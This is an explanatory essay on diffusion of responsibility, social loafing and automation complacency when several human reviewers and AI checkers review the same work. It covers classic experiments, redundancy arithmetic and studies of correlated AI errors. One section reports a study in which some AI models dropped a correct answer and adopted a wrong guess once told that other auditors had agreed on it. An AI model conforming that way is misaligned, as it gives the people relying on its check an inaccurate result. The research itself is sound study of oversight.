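# Diffusion of responsibility when several reviewers and an AI check the same work

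## What happens to effort when a check is shared

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to act less, or to feel less responsible for acting, when others could also act. Psychologists first studied it in witnesses to emergencies. It also matters when several people check the same work before it goes out, as auditors, nurses, radiologists and programmers do, now often alongside software. Organisations add checkers, human or automated, because they expect to catch more errors, but whether they do depends partly on how hard each checker still looks.

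Suppose an AI system reads a company's draft report, which contains a table of costs, and flags two spelling mistakes. The first reviewer knows the AI has read the draft and concentrates on the argument. The second reviewer sees a tidy draft that a colleague has approved and assumes somebody has compared the figures with the spreadsheet. Both reviewers think the figures are someone else's job, so nobody checks them, and the report goes out with a wrong total that a client later notices.

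A case like this raises the questions of whether each checker does less than they would alone and who is responsible for an error that all of them miss. Either problem can occur without the other. Three diligent checkers may miss an error that nobody was assigned to look for, and a careless checker may miss one that was clearly his to catch. Ethicists call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several people the problem of many hands.

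### Forms of shared checking

In redundant checking, two or more checkers look for the same errors in the same work. This differs from a division of labour, in which one person checks the figures and another the wording. The reviewers in the example thought they were checking redundantly, but each had privately chosen which parts to check, and both left out the same table.

In a parallel check, the checkers examine the same work separately, without building on each other's results. In a sequential check, they examine it one after the other. The later checker either sees what the earlier one marked or approved (a visible check) or works from a clean copy (a blinded check). *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment on industrial inspection, used a simple visible check. Students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, believing that a robot arm had already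 inspected the same boards and marked the defects in red. Such marks save time, but they also make an unmarked board look like one on which the earlier checker found nothing.

Checkers who work blind will sometimes disagree. Some procedures then add arbitration, a further decision that settles the disagreement. Others do without it and, for example, act on any error that any checker reports. An error that every checker misses never reaches the arbitrator, because it produces no disagreement.

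### Social loafing

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task shared with others than into the same task done alone. The oldest evidence comes from Ringelmann, who found that men pulling together exerted less force than the sum of their separate pulls. One man averaged 63 kg, three men together 160 kg and eight men 248 kg, less than four times the solo figure. Psychologists long knew these results only from a 1927 German summary, and Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, described Ringelmann as a German psychologist. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, returned to his own article and reported that he was a French agricultural engineer who collected his data in the 1880s and mainly wanted to compare methods of pushing and pulling a load.

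A group pulling a rope can fall short of its members' combined strength because they pull at different moments or in different directions (a loss of coordination) or because each pulls less hard (a loss of motivation). Ringelmann attributed the shortfall to lost coordination, though he was aware that lost motivation was also possible. Two proofreaders with separate copies cannot interfere with each other as rope-pullers can, so only the loss of motivation would apply to them.

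Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, separated lost effort from poor coordination. They first repeated the rope-pulling experiment with 102 male students in groups of six. Output per person dropped when a second and a third man joined, but adding more men made no significant difference. They then tested 36 other students, each of whom wore a blindfold and pulled at the front of the rope with up to five of the experimenters' helpers behind him. The helpers swayed the rope and made sounds of exertion but did not pull, so only the student's belief about the others varied. Students who believed that two others were pulling with them pulled at only 85% of their solo strength.

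Latane and colleagues found this convincing but saw another possible explanation. Anyone not pulling stood and watched, so a student had the largest audience when he pulled alone. He might have pulled harder alone to show off, rather than slacking in the group. In their own experiments, Latane and colleagues had people make noise instead of pulling a rope, and in the second they kept the audience constant.

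In the first experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone, in pairs, in fours or all six together, while a meter measured the sound pressure. In the second, six new groups shouted while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of other people shouting, so that no student could hear himself or the others. On some trials, one student heard through his headphones that one other person or the whole group would shout with him, while the rest heard that he would shout alone. He then shouted alone, believing that others were shouting with him.

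The table gives output per person as a share of solo output.

| Study | Real groups | Pretended groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann, rope | 93% in twos, 85% in threes, 49% in eights | none |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope | 91% in twos, 82% in threes, 78% in sixes | 90% in twos, 85% in threes, 86% in sixes |
| Latane and colleagues, clapping and cheering | 71% in twos, 51% in fours, 40% in sixes | none |
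| Latane and colleagues, shouting with headphones | 66% in twos, 36% in sixes | 82% in twos, 74% in sixes |

Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough division of the loss. On the rope, trios lost 18 percentage points in real groups and 15 in pretended ones, so reduced effort explains most of the shortfall. In shouting, people lost 34 points in real pairs and 18 when they only believed they had a partner. Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort caused about half the loss in shouting. That fits the pairs better than the groups of six, where reduced effort accounts for 26 of the 64 points lost. A single imagined companion reduced effort by 10% on the rope and 18% in shouting, and four more reduced it only a little further. If the same pattern held for checking, most of the drop in effort would come with the second checker.

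One of the explanations that Latane and colleagues offered for why people hold back is that sharing a reward weakens the incentive to work harder. Suppose that a group of *n* people earns a reward in proportion to its total output and splits it equally. If everyone works to capacity, each receives *n* × 1/*n*, the same as for working alone. But a member who works a little harder keeps only 1/*n* of what the extra effort earns, or a quarter in a group of four. The others cannot tell his contribution from theirs, so they can neither credit nor blame him for it. On this account, the remedy is identifiability, the degree to which an observer can tell each person's contribution apart from the group's result. Latane and colleagues also suggested that people may expect others to slack and match them, or may settle for a total that seems loud enough and leave part of it to the rest.

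Loafing could be worse in checking than in shouting, because every voice adds to the noise, but a second report of the same wrong total adds nothing. A checker who trusts a colleague therefore has a better excuse for easing off than someone pulling on a rope with others. But the students were making noise in a soundproofed room with nothing at stake, while a nurse or an auditor has a patient or a licence to think of. The percentages in the table therefore don't show how much less a professional checks when others share the work. The early study most similar to checking is one by Richard Petty and colleagues in 1977, which Latane and colleagues mention briefly. People who evaluated poems and editorials felt that they put in less mental effort when they were among other unidentifiable evaluators than when they alone were responsible. They were estimating their own effort, so this doesn't show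 that their judgements were worse.

In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, one of the experimenters in the shouting studies, combined 78 studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people working collectively put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people working alone. If effort follows a normal distribution, the typical group member works about as hard as a solo worker at the 33rd percentile, which is a moderate loss. The loss varied considerably, however. *Lean back or lean in?* summarises their findings: loafing increases when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when the task seems to have little value, when a co-worker performs well and when members' inputs duplicate one another.

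Much of this describes a routine second check. The work is dull, the earlier checker is usually right, the contributions overlap by design, and the file records an approval without showing how carefully anyone read. But people often do better at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, which psychologists call social facilitation, and they may compete when each person's share is recognisable. A second checker whose findings appear under their own name could in principle work harder than one who works alone.

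### Diffusion of responsibility

Loafing reduces effort on a task that people have already taken up, while diffusion of responsibility can stop them from taking it up at all. Darley and Latane's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without calling the police. Later researchers have disputed that account, but the experiment does not depend on it. Darley and Latane suspected that the witnesses had failed to act because there were so many of them, whereas commentators had blamed apathy or urban alienation.

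Darley and Latané placed students in separate rooms, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and every voice except the student's own came from a tape. One of the recorded speakers mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. The student could not find out what the other listeners were doing, and the experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

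Eighty-five percent of the students who believed that only they could hear the victim responded before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Average response times across the three groups rose from 52 to 93 to 166 seconds. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening did. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction of the effect is clear.

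More listeners also means more people who might help, and Darley and Latane worked out what this meant for the victim. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. Putting in the rates for the end of the fit gives about 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The additional people made up for one another's hesitation and achieved nothing more. During the first minute the victim was worse off with five listeners than with one. (What extra checkers add under other assumptions is a matter of the same kind of arithmetic.)

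Darley and Latané gave three reasons why a person in a group might hold back. The duty to act no longer falls on anyone in particular, and the blame for failing to act is shared. People who cannot see what the others are doing can also assume that somebody has already dealt with the problem. The second reviewer in the opening example assumed this about the figures.

Indifference explains little of this. Many of the students who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked anxiously whether the victim was all right; the experimenters thought they were still undecided. Scores on personality scales, including one for social responsibility, did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups later said that they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did, yet they had responded less often than students in smaller groups. This is a reason to be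 wary of surveys in which checkers report that a colleague's presence does not affect their care.

The comparison with checking is limited because everyone within earshot notices a seizure and only has to decide whether to respond, whereas a reviewer has to look for an error in a table to find it. Diffusion of responsibility can therefore affect a check at two points. A reviewer may not search the table because they assume others will, or may notice an odd figure and say nothing because they assume others have seen it too.

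### Automation complacency and automation bias

A person working alone with a machine can also check too little. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or treating its silence as a sign that all is well. In a paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley trace both monitoring failures and biased decisions to over-reliance.

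Researchers differ on where to draw the line between automation bias and complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate them by the machine's error. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. If an AI checker wrongly changes a correct total and the reviewer accepts the change, that is bias on either definition. If both miss a wrong total, Wickens and colleagues would call it complacency, and others would call it a bias towards trusting the checker's silence. Partly because of this overlap, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, combined the two in a single account based on attention. In their review, complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.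 Both effects occur in experts as well as novices, and according to the review, simple practice or training does not eliminate them.

This explanation differs from the one for social loafing, and the remedies may differ too. Putting a reviewer's name on the result should discourage loafing, because anonymity makes loafing easy. It does less for a reviewer who has four other documents open and a tool that was right the last fifty times, although it may lead him to pay more attention to the document. In the report with the wrong total, the first reviewer may have been complacent about the software, while the second left the figures to the first. The finished file would look the same under either explanation. Distinguishing between them requires comparing how people check the same material alone, with a human partner and with a machine.

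## How much an extra checker adds, and when it subtracts

A second reader should find some of the errors that the first missed. The gain shrinks if both read less carefully because they share the job, and shrinks further if they tend to overlook the same things. A simple calculation shows how large these effects must be before two checkers do worse than one.

### Two independent checkers

Let *m* be a checker's miss rate, the share of the errors present that the checker fails to find. Someone who catches 80% has a miss rate of 0.2. An error gets past a group only if every member misses it. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is the product of the miss rates, so

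catch rate of the group = 1 − *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Suppose one checker alone catches 80% of errors. Two who each still catch 80% together catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, and a third would bring the total to 99.2%. But suppose sharing the job makes the two less careful, so that each catches only 60%. Together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%, so the second checker still adds something, but only four percentage points instead of sixteen.

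If one careful checker working alone catches 80% of errors, two checkers who miss errors independently do no better than that one when each catches only about 55%, because each then misses about 45% and together they miss 20%. Each would have to lose almost a third of their solo catch rate before the second checker became useless. The margin is smaller for better checkers. If one person alone catches 95%, a pair breaks even when each catches 78%, a loss of less than a fifth.

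An extra checker cannot lower the catch rate if nobody's effort changes and someone acts on every reported error. But the formula leaves out false alarms and the time an extra check takes from other work.

### Correlated misses

Two accountants who trained at the same firm may both skip the footnotes, and some errors are hard for anyone to see. For two checkers whose misses are correlated,

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

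Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors at full effort and 40% at reduced effort. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses across all the errors present, so that *r* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. With *r* = 0.3 and full effort, both miss 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 8.8% of errors, so the pair catches 91.2%. At reduced effort, both miss 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 23.2%, so the pair catches 76.8%, which is less than the 80% that one checker catches alone at full effort.

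If two checkers have equal miss rates and their misses have correlation *r*, the second catches (1 − *r*) times their usual share of the errors the first missed. For example, when *r* is 0.3, a checker who catches 60% of errors overall catches only 42% of those the first missed. The table gives the pair's catch rate at several levels of effort and correlation. The last row shows how much each must catch for the pair to match one person who catches 80%.

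| Each checker catches | Pair, *r* = 0 | Pair, *r* = 0.3 | Pair, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.0% | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| 70% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 84.0% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Break-even | 55% each | 64% each | 72% each |

Checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never influence each other. Suppose that half the errors in a report are so obvious that everyone catches them, and that each of two checkers has a 60% chance of catching any of the others. Each checker catches 80% of all errors. Both miss 16% of the harder errors, or 8% of the total, so together they catch 92%, compared with 96% if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.25.

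### Errors that AI models share

An organisation's AI checkers can make the same errors even if they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

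Kohli converts the correlation *r* between judges' errors into a number of effective votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* judges. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6. Hard items explain little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the annotators disagreed, so items that are hard for models but easy for people would not count as hard.

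Code review is closer to ordinary checking. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, whereas fewer than one would be expected to escape them all if their misses were independent. Together the models found about 91%, which is 13 percentage points more than the best model found alone. Two checkers who each catch 80% of flaws would achieve roughly the same result if the correlation between their misses were *r* = 0.3.

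Checkers can all miss the same error when catching it requires knowledge that the work does not contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests with planted bugs, one of which broke a medical coding rule that certain codes for external causes of injury can never be the principal diagnosis. Four models had five attempts each, and all missed the violation every time. The rule appears in published guidelines, and a reader cannot infer it from the code under review. A fifth or sixth model would probably have missed it too, but a hospital coder might have caught it at once.

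Other studies measure how often models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. This rate differs from the formula's *r*, but it matters for arbitration, which happens only when checkers disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

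In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. A team that investigates every error any checker reports can benefit from a correct report even when only one checker makes it, but it also has to read all the incorrect reports.

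*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These are correlations in the size and direction of errors, so they can't go directly into the formula for misses. Results for pairs of models also don't give the correlation between a person and a model, which may well be lower.

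An average can also hide a useful checker. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that Kohli's effective votes are not designed to detect an extra check whose value lies in a small, identifiable set of cases. A tool that only recalculates totals would add little to the average catch rate, but it might be the only checker to find the wrong total in the client's report.

### When models are told about other checkers

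The models in these studies worked separately. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answers change when it is told that other models will check its work. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work out an identifier from three linked facts hidden among log entries, and they included a wrong guess in every prompt. In some trials they also named fictitious auditors who would correct any mistakes. When they named two or more, they added that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong guess.

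Without auditors, the models almost never adopted the wrong guess. Naming a single auditor, without saying what that auditor believed, changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth combination, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. When the prompt named two auditors who had agreed on the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to between 9% and 43%, depending on the texts. Gemini's lowest average was 59%. Claude never adopted the wrong guess, however many auditors the prompt named.

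Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but most of the damage looks more like conformity. The single-auditor condition, which is closest to having a colleague who will also read the report, usually made little difference. Moving from one auditor to two changed both the number of auditors and the claim of agreement. For anyone who chains AI checkers together, the experiment is mainly a reason to have each model reach its own conclusion before seeing another's, and to test the particular model in use.

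### Why a careful checker may ease off

People can have a good reason to check less when someone else is also checking. Suppose a report contains an error that would cost the firm €10,000, and ten more minutes with the figures would raise a reviewer's chance of catching it by five percentage points. If she is the only reviewer, those minutes are worth €500. If a colleague independently catches 80% of such errors, four-fifths of her extra catches would duplicate his, so the same minutes are worth €100 and she may reasonably spend them on something else.

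Her reasoning assumes that she and her colleague miss errors independently. The errors that take ten more minutes to find are probably the harder ones, which her colleague is also more likely to miss. If so, the extra minutes are worth more than €100, and a reviewer who assumes independence will stop too soon.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, turns this into a model of a team. Each of *n* members chooses a miss rate *m*, and a lower miss rate costs more effort, *c*(*m*). If an error is present, with probability *q*, and everyone misses it, each member suffers the full penalty *B*. When all members choose alike, each stops where

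*q* × *m*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B* = −*c*′(*m*)

The left side is what a member gains from a slightly lower miss rate, and the right side is what the member gives up to achieve it. A catch matters only if the other *n* − 1 members miss the error, so the gain shrinks as the team grows and each member chooses a higher miss rate. This happens even though each member's penalty stays the same.

Adding a checker may lead the team as a whole to catch more or less. Cheng shows that the result depends on how quickly the effort needed for extra care falls as a member relaxes. If relaxing a little saves a lot of effort, members relax only a little and the larger team is more reliable. If they must relax a great deal to save much effort, the larger team is less reliable.

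Under a simple model of searching, extra reviewers save one another time but neither raise nor lower the share of errors the team catches. The model assumes that every minute of reading finds the same fraction of the remaining errors and takes the same effort. A reviewer who would stop after finding 80% of the errors when working alone stops at 55% with a partner, and the pair still catches 80%. In a team of five, each would stop at about 28%.

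### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

In that example only the total number of minutes matters. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares such cases with others in which the best or the worst individual effort decides the result, using city walls as illustrations. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total work of its builders. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters, and if one wall varies in height, only its lowest point matters.

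The quality of a review can depend on the reviewers' total effort, the best single effort or the weakest one. When two reviewers read the same text for spelling mistakes, their total effort matters. When an error shows up only if someone recalculates a table from the original spreadsheet, the best effort matters, because one person doing so is enough. When one reviewer checks the figures and another the legal terms, the weakest effort matters, because the report is only as sound as its worse-checked part.

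Varian finds that when reliability depends on total or best effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the effort required does all the work and the others free-ride. When it depends on the weakest effort, there is no point in doing more than the least willing member, so everyone settles at that member's level. A larger team is more likely to include someone who finds checking easy, which helps if total effort counts, but also someone who finds it a burden, which makes the system less reliable if the weakest effort counts.

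Varian also finds that when people act one after the other, reliability depends on their total effort, and the later person can see what the earlier one did, reliability is the same as or lower than when both choose at once. This is because the earlier person can do nothing and leave the work to the later one. To avoid this, Varian recommends that the person with less to gain go first. In an ordinary sequential check, however, the second reader sees only an approval and has to guess how much reading went into it.

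### The volunteer's dilemma

Some of a reviewer's decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to open a spreadsheet or report an odd figure. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models such decisions as a game and links it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had observed. If at least one player acts, everyone receives a benefit, *b*, but each player who acts gives up a smaller amount, *c*. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

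The players would do well if they agreed that one of them would always act. Without such an agreement, suppose that each holds back with probability *x*. Acting brings *b* − *c* for certain. Holding back brings *b* if any of the other *n* − 1 players acts, which is worth *b*(1 − *x*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. People will mix the two only if they are equally good, which requires *x*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. All *n* players hold back with probability *x*ⁿ, so

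P(nobody acts) = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Suppose the burden of acting is a fifth as large as the benefit. One person alone always acts. With two people, each acts 80% of the time and nobody acts 4% of the time. With five, each acts 33% of the time and nobody acts about 13% of the time. In very large groups, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%. Adding people makes failure more likely because each person becomes so much less likely to act that the extra potential volunteers don't make up for it.

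Experiments support the prediction that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but typically not the prediction that larger groups are less likely to have a volunteer (*Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, 2025). In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but those groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups ranging from 3 to about 100, for a benefit of €10. When volunteering cost €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In a group of about 100, 21% volunteered, although the predicted rate was less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer.

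The game is therefore better at explaining why each person holds back than at predicting whether the group fails. Its players also know that something needs to be done, as did the people who heard the seizure. Reviewers often don't know whether there is a problem to catch, so a large group of them could still fail where a large group in the laboratory succeeded.

### Loafing, reallocation and queues

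When reviewers share work, a lower catch rate for each of them need not be a loss. If each minute of reading finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, a reviewer who catches 80% in an hour catches 55% in half an hour. Two reviewers could each spend half an hour on the figures, together catch 80% of the errors there, and each have half an hour left for the argument. A firm that paid for their time and bore the cost of any mistake might choose this. It is loafing if they read less because the firm would bear that cost instead of them, or because nobody could tell who had read what. It is a misjudgement if they read less because they overrate each other's care.

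Queues can produce the same fall in effort. Requiring two approvals for every document doubles the reading, and if the firm hires nobody, each reader has half as long per document. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts while other tasks wait. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and examines it only if that chance exceeds

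θ/(κ*K*)

where θ is the cost of delaying the other tasks, κ measures how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk, and *K* is the loss if an error escapes. As the queue grows, θ rises, and so does the threshold. In one of their calculations, a shift towards riskier drafts raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, because careful checking of so many risky drafts lengthened the queue. A draft with a one-in-five chance of error would get a review before the shift and none after it.

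Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result from theory and did not observe reviewers at work. But it explains how scrutiny can fall without loafing or bias towards the machine, and it suggests giving reviewers more time or fewer documents rather than naming the reviewer. That would help an overloaded reviewer but would not necessarily make a loafing one read more. Comparing the catch rate before and after a firm adds a second approval cannot separate these causes, because the number of checkers and the workload change together. A fair comparison keeps the documents and the time per document the same and changes only what the reviewer believes about the other checker.

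## Laboratory experiments with a human or a robot partner

Experimenters can make that comparison in a laboratory, where they can also plant errors and count how many each person finds. Psychologists have done this since the late 1990s, mostly with students at a computer. The results show fairly consistently that adding a second person to watch a machine helps less than it would if the two people checked independently. The results are less consistent on whether people put in less effort when their partner is a robot or an AI system, as they do with a human partner.

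### Flight crews with an automated aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka first measured how an automated aid affects a person working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

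The aid still helped overall because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44), but they answered after the flights, so they may not have held this belief before they missed the events.

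In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added a co-pilot. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch for events, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the false instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

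Missing 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, together they would miss just under 10%, or about 0.6 of the six events. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment should have detected a gain that large.

It is less clear why the co-pilots added so little. They may have relied on the pilot, or the multiplication may have taken up their attention. Both students may also have waited for the aid to announce events and so missed the same ones. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) later pointed out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that the experiment recorded what the crew did but not how closely each member watched. They also cite a 2001 paper on aircrews by Mosier and others as finding no obvious advantage for teams. But Skitka notes that the parallel NASA study with professional pilots had only crews of two, so the direct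 comparison with people working alone comes from students.

Telling people to check did not help much either. One group of students was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they must, and a third learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 false instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. None of the training reduced the number of missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen reduced neither kind of error. When the aid fails to announce an event, a crew has no instruction to verify and so no cue to look.

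### The simulated chemical plant

In experiments published in 2007 and 2013, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured how often people checked an automated system. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often than those who believed they were alone, and had a higher risk of missing its failures. Neither experiment compared a pair's combined work with one person's. Such a comparison would have been difficult because people working alone already checked almost as much as they could.

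Cymek and colleagues made the comparison in 2016 with 36 people, nearly all students, who did three tasks at once on a simulated control-room screen. They ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it was about to take. People could check the diagnosis by clicking two buttons that revealed the underlying readings, and the researchers counted a full cross-check only if they clicked both. Anyone who did not start within five seconds could no longer check that chamber, and the next one soon appeared.

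The experimenters told some participants that they alone were responsible for supervising the system. They told others that they shared this task, but not the other two, with a partner on the far side of a partition. Both members of each pair were told that only their team's performance would count, and that a diagnosis either of them checked would count as checked for both.

People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. Together, two partners covered 125. If each partner had checked as many diagnoses as people did alone, and chosen them independently, a pair would have covered about 137. At the rate partners actually checked, independent choices would have covered about 119. The pairs' shortfall therefore came from each partner checking fewer diagnoses rather than from extra overlap between them.

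The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel out most of what a second person adds. That may be right, but with so few pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of 11%. The change over time is more worrying. The session lasted only 48 minutes, and pairs lost most of their lead after the first eight. People working alone began to check slightly more often, perhaps because they had learned the routine, while people with a partner checked slightly less often.

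The automated system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results measure effort, not errors caught. The researchers also did not report how people performed on the chemical and coolant tasks, so people with a partner may have moved their effort to those tasks instead of withholding it.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures for participants to find and a possible remedy. In two experiments, people monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner were told that only the team's performance would count. This group cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even a pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

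A loss of a quarter is the same as the fall from 80% to 60% in the earlier calculation, where a pair found only four percentage points more failures than one person alone. A small experiment might not detect that gain. If one person alone finds more than about 89% of failures, the same loss makes a pair slightly worse than one person.

Other people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They monitored the system and found failures about as well as people working alone, and pairs of them outperformed individuals. Since the feedback was due only at the end, it can't have taught anyone to check better. The difference was that these people expected their own misses to come to light. This fits the 1993 meta-analysis, which found that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contributions, and it is the most direct evidence that a simple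 change in procedure can restore effort. An employer who wants to copy it needs a way to know which errors each person missed.

Accountability has not always worked, however. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. It may be that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check carefully. Nearly all the group's experiments before 2000 studied people working alone. If these pilots also flew alone, their errors could already be traced to them, so telling them they were accountable added little. In Berlin, the promise of feedback brought people with a partner back to the level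 of people without one, but no higher.

### When the second checker sees the first one's work

The partners in the simulated plant checked in parallel. In a 2022 experiment, Cymek and Manzey instead had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second person could see how well the first had performed. According to the summary in *Lean back or lean in?*, second checkers who found that the first made almost no errors checked less often as time went on, and then missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

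Such a decline is partly reasonable, because extra care achieves less when the first checker catches nearly everything. In a blinded check, the second checker would still encounter every defect and would not see, as the work went on, how well the first checker was doing.

The circuit-board experiment of 2023, also from Berlin, replaced the first person with a robot arm. Its 42 participants each spent about 90 minutes on 320 images containing 96 defects. A blur covered each image except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of a board each person uncovered and for how long. One group worked alone. The other saw the robot's red marks and had to look for defects it had missed and remove wrong marks. The robot had inspected nothing, and the researchers had chosen the marks. They marked all 72 defects in the first 240 images and 19 of the 24 in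 the last 80, so the robot appeared to have found 94.8% of the defects.

People working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five unmarked defects, compared with 4.23 for people working alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered (about 90%) or in how long they took. Both sped up, from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 at the end, and both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

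This small result depends on five defects per person. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the finding needs repeating with more people. Their statistical tests of search time and area left out the last 80 images, which contained all the robot's misses, although average search times looked similar for those images too.

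The robot was still a useful partner. People working alone caught 80% of the 96 defects, or about 77. A person and the robot together caught about 94, assuming that people kept the robot's correct marks. They missed about 1.7 defects, but would have missed only about 0.8 if the person had searched as well as people did alone. The loss of attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects, though it barely changed the overall catch rate.

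### Loafing, rare defects or distracting marks

The Berlin researchers suggest that people with the robot kept searching but took in less of what they saw, which would explain why search time and area stayed the same. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which people opened all the information they needed to spot an automated assistant's error, but missed it and could not say what the information had been. This explanation doesn't show that social loafing was the cause, because people can take in less of what they see for other reasons.

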